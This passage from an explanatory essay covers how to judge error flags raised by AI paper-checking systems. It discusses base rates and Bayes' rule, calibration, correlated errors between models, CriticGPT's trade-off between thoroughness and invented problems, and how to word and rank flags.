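Checking takes time whether or not the flag is right, but it pays off only if the flag is right. It is therefore worthwhile when

chance that the flag is right > cost of checking / benefit of catching the error

Suppose a researcher plans to build on a paper. Checking a flag would take 20 minutes, and catching a real error would save 20 hours of wasted work, so checking is worthwhile if the flag has more than about a 1.7% chance of being right (20 minutes out of 1,200). On SPOT, about 6% of o3's flags matched an error the authors had admitted. At that rate, checking a flag saves 72 minutes of work on average, so the researcher should check. But the odds are still about 16 to 1 against the flag, so there is no reason to believe it before checking.

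The threshold depends on the reader and the error. If the check takes two hours of a specialist's time, the threshold rises to 10% and the same flag is no longer worth checking. If the error is a wrong table number that would waste one minute of a reader's time, a 20-minute check isn't worthwhile even if the flag is certainly right. The formula also assumes that a check always reveals whether the flag is right. If the researcher would recognise a real error only half the time, the threshold doubles to 3.3%.

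Believing a flag means thinking it is more than 50% likely to be right. Acting on it in public usually requires much more confidence, because a false accusation harms someone else. If a false accusation does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, accusing someone is justified only when the flag is more than 95% likely to be right. Even the GPT-5 checker's 83% precision falls short of that. The effort of checking a flag is small compared with the harm of a false accusation, so it makes sense to check before deciding whether to accuse anyone.

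### How likely an accusation is to be right

To estimate the chance that an accusation is right, a reader needs three numbers: the base rate *b* of papers with a decisive error; the share *r* of those errors that the system catches; and the share *f* of sound papers that it wrongly accuses. Bayes' rule combines them:

chance that an accusation is right = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers have a decisive error and the system catches 60% of them, or 30. If it also flags 20% of the 950 sound papers, that adds 190 false alarms, and only 30 of its 220 flags are right, or about 14%. If it catches the same 30 errors but flags just 2% of the sound papers, there are 19 false alarms, and 30 of 49 flags are right, or about 61%.

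The base rate matters as much as the false accusations do:

| Papers with a decisive error | Accusation right if 20% of sound papers are accused | Accusation right if 2% are accused |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 23% |
| 5% | 14% | 61% |
| 25% | 50% | 91% |
| 50% | 75% | 97% |

By the same numbers, at a base rate of 5%, a clean report roughly halves the risk that a paper has a decisive error, from 5% to between 2% and 3%.

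In practice nobody knows the base rate, and a scan alone can't supply it. At ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, the checker that Bianchi and colleagues built flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 23.8% of papers. Suppose it catches 60% of the papers that have one. The same 23.8% could then result from very different base rates. If the checker wrongly flags 20% of the other papers, the base rate is 9.5% and only 24% of its flags are right. If it wrongly flags 2% of them, the base rate is about 38% and 95% of its flags are right.

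The base rate may also change over time. The checker raised an average of 3.8 flags per NeurIPS paper for 2021 and 5.9 for 2025. The average also rose when Bianchi and colleagues gave the checker only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices don't fully explain the increase. A base rate estimated from 2021 papers may therefore be too low for recent ones.

### What the flag is about

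The base rate is only a starting point, because some flags deserve more trust than others. A feature of a flag should raise confidence only if it is more common among correct flags than false ones.

The kind of error is one such feature, though the evidence is mixed. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, mathematical objections did much worse than general ones, and automated judges found as many as 67% of them clearly false on machine-learning papers. Results from Bianchi and colleagues suggest that 67% is not typical of the field. People rejected 53 of the 316 flags they judged, and 54% of the flags in the full scan were mathematical. If the 316 had the same mix, about 171 were mathematical, and even if all 53 rejected flags were among them, only 31% of the mathematical flags would be false. Mathematical flags deserve extra caution, but how much depends on the checker.

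It also helps to ask what the objection takes for granted. The specialists who reviewed flags for Son and colleagues found false ones that failed in different ways:

- o3 objected that the yields in a chemistry paper rested on a single ultraviolet measurement. The authors had confirmed them by a second method, nuclear magnetic resonance. When a flag complains that something is missing, the first step is to search the paper and its supplement.
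- Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that a theorem contradicted the paper's own derivation. Its calculations were reasonable, but one of the facts it fed into them was false. The most useful thing to check in such an argument may be its premises.
- o3 objected to a claim that certain reactions were fully reversible at room temperature. Chemists generally regard energy barriers as low as the ones in question as low enough for that. A chemist could dismiss this flag quickly, while an outsider might find it persuasive.

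A model's memory can also be right. One paper that Bianchi and colleagues scanned described a dataset of 30 million pairs and reported training on the first 15 million. The checker objected that the dataset has only about 0.3 million pairs, and a human reviewer agreed. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the figure in training. A reader who doesn't know the dataset can't tell from the flag alone whether the model remembered correctly, but can find out by looking up the dataset.

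### Whether someone can check it

Readers can reasonably check weaker flags when checking takes little effort. But being easy to check doesn't make a flag more likely to be right, since many false mathematical objections are also easy to test. Confidence in a flag should rise only after it has passed the check.

Skepthical, the reviewing system in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, runs some of these checks before a person sees the report. Its models must support each number with a quotation of at least eight consecutive words from the paper. Its algebra software evaluates equations at ten random points, and its citation check gives one of five verdicts, from "supported" to "contradicted" or "unrelated".

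A calculation can still confirm a false flag if it compares the wrong things. The two acid concentrations that o3 called contradictory did differ, but they described different liquids, which subtraction couldn't have shown. Correct algebra can also start from a wrong equation, so Skepthical has a second model compare equations that a paper states without derivation against their standard forms, though this again relies on the model's memory.

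### Whether it comes up again

A reader can run the model again and see whether it raises the same flag. If real errors recur in a second run twice as often as false alarms do, a recurrence doubles the odds that the flag is right. A flag with a 6% chance of being right would then have about an 11% chance. But a model that misreads a symbol once may well misread it every time, and if false alarms recur as often as real errors, the second run adds no information.

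In SPOT, Son and colleagues counted how often the models found each listed error again, but not how often false alarms recurred. A reader would need both to judge a flag by whether it recurs. Their results show that a flag's failure to recur is weak evidence against it, because models often found a real error in one run and missed it in the next. If a model has a 25% chance of finding an error in each run, a rule that keeps only flags raised in two runs out of two will keep that error one time in 16.

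### How sure the model sounds

A quick way to judge an objection is to ask the model how confident it is. This works if the model is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the objections it rates as 70% likely to be right are right.

SPOT calculates a model's confidence from how often the model found each listed error, not from anything the model stated. Son and colleagues report that "confidence correlates only weakly with pass@4", the share of errors caught at least once in four runs, but this compares two summaries of the model's detection rate and so doesn't show that the model is badly calibrated.

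The weak correlation is a reason not to read much into these confidence scores, but it doesn't show whether a model is right nine times out of ten when its stated confidence is 90%. A reader also couldn't compute the same score for a new flag, because the calculation requires a list of known errors.

Readers who use a checker regularly can measure its calibration by recording its stated confidence and whether each flag was right. If 12 of the 20 flags labeled "highly confident" were right, the label means a roughly 60% chance of being right for that model on that kind of paper. With only 20 flags, this estimate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, but it is still better than taking the label at face value.

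### Why agreement between models counts for less

Agreement between two models would be strong evidence of an error if the models made their mistakes independently. Suppose one model's objection has a 30% chance of being right, and a second model raises the same objection half the time when the error is real. If the second model would repeat a false objection only 5% of the time, its agreement raises the chance to 81%. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, and the second would repeat a false objection 30% of the time, the chance rises only to 42%.

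Models do share errors on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models on a 71-model leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

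*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A reader therefore can't avoid shared mistakes just by consulting the best models from several companies.

A majority vote among models can also reject a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it. An error that only one model flags may therefore be real.

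Some of this overlap arises because certain cases are hard for every model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested teams of models on tasks such as the cooperative card game Hanabi, found that shared difficulty alone would make joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as they would be if the models erred independently. Copies of the more accurate models failed together even more often. Mixing different models removed the extra failures but not those due to shared difficulty.

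None of these studies measured false flags on scientific papers, where agreement between models might be stronger evidence of a real error. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, but a model can object to almost anything in a paper, so two models will rarely raise the same false flag by chance. When two models do share a false flag, something in the text has often misled both, such as a square root that the PDF conversion dropped. The reviewing systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* caught only some of the same planted errors, but this doesn't show how often they raised the same false flags.

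A second opinion is therefore most useful when it can't fail in the same way as the first. The second model could read the original page images instead of the converted text, or check the paper without seeing the first model's flag. A person may be better still. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That gap is large enough to favour asking a colleague before asking a third model, although forecasting is a different task from error checking.

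Another drawback of asking a second model to judge the flag is that a weak model may reject a strong model's best flags. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, sometimes marking those models' correct answers wrong. The judges also overrated less accurate models, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

### How an assistant should word a flag

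A well-worded flag gives the reader what they need for these decisions: where the problem is, why it is a problem, what would settle the question, and how sure the model is. For the multiplication error in the black-plastic study, an assistant could write:

> The dose comparison gives 42,000 nanograms a day for a 60-kilogram adult, but 7,000 × 60 is 420,000. The estimated intake is therefore about 8% of the reference dose, not 83%. This objection is almost certainly right, and redoing the multiplication will settle it.

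The other error in that passage came from a formula in a 2018 study. An assistant that hadn't read the study would have had no grounds for claiming an error, but it could have pointed out what it had not checked:

> The intake of 34,700 nanograms a day depends on a formula from a 2018 study, which I have not read. Comparing the calculation with that study would show whether the formula was applied correctly. I have no specific evidence of an error.

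The first note is an objection and the second is a suggestion. If the assistant worded them alike, readers would either trust the suggestion too much or the objection too little.

A proposed correction can also help, because it specifies the supposed mistake. Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-5 suggest fixes for the mistakes their checker found, and it gave correct ones for 75.8% of them. It was supposed to answer "No immediate fix" when a problem would need substantial rewriting. Since about a quarter of the mistakes got no correct fix, a suggested correction needs checking too.

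The order of the flags matters because readers may stop before the end. An assistant should rank a possible flaw in the main result above a minor slip, even if the flaw is much less likely to be real. Suppose a flag on a central proof has a 10% chance of being right, takes 30 minutes to check and would save 20 hours if right. On average, checking it saves four times as much time as it takes. For a typo that is 95% likely to be real, takes one minute to check and would save two minutes, the ratio is only 1.9.

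Flags need separate labels for severity and confidence, because "major" describes how serious the error would be if the flag is right, not how likely the flag is to be right. Models also misjudge severity, as the GPT-5 checker did, so a reader with a lot at stake should at least skim the minor flags.

### Whether to mention doubtful flags

People disagree about whether an assistant should report an objection that is probably wrong. Some would leave it out, because false alarms take up readers' attention and may lead them to ignore the next warning. Others would include it, because some doubtful objections are right and readers can't check those they never see.

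*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports this trade-off in computer code. The OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them, then to rate critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, but it also reported more problems that did not exist.

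Longer critiques caught more bugs and also contained more invented problems and trivial complaints. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest total of two terms:

predicted quality + length bonus × number of comments

A larger bonus favoured longer critiques. The four settings McAleese and colleagues tried produced critiques averaging about two, three, four and five comments. They didn't know which setting would work best for their eventual purpose, training ChatGPT. Finding out would have meant repeating all the data collection and training at each setting, which was too expensive.

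Having a person edit the critique improved the trade-off. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some but less often added their own. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than contractors produced alone. This is a reason to show doubtful flags to someone with the time and skill to reject them. But a busy author might take less care than the contractors, who were paid for the work and spent about 50 minutes on a typical piece of code when they wrote a critique.

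McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. CriticGPT probably drew attention to real problems that people had missed. But the 24% covers only answers it had criticised, and its critiques may also have persuaded some contractors of problems that weren't there.

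What readers lose when a checker withholds its less certain flags depends on how likely those flags are to be right and how serious the errors are. Suppose a checker has ten flags that are each 60% likely to be right and forty that are each 10% likely. Showing only the ten would reveal about six real errors and hide about four. At 20 minutes per flag, readers would spend about 33 minutes for each real error found among the ten, and 3 hours and 20 minutes for each one found among the forty. Checking the forty is still worthwhile if each error would otherwise waste 20 hours, but not if most are slips.

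An assistant can also do something between staying silent and listing every possible error. Skepthical puts numerical statements that only one of its two extracting models identified in a separate list of unverified items, and its report marks findings that no program has confirmed. An assistant could similarly put its doubtful flags in a short separate list, each with the check that would settle it. It can leave out doubtful flags about minor slips, which are rarely worth even a quick check. The rule has to be stricter for a public report, because a false alarm there harms the paper's author rather than a reader who chose to look.
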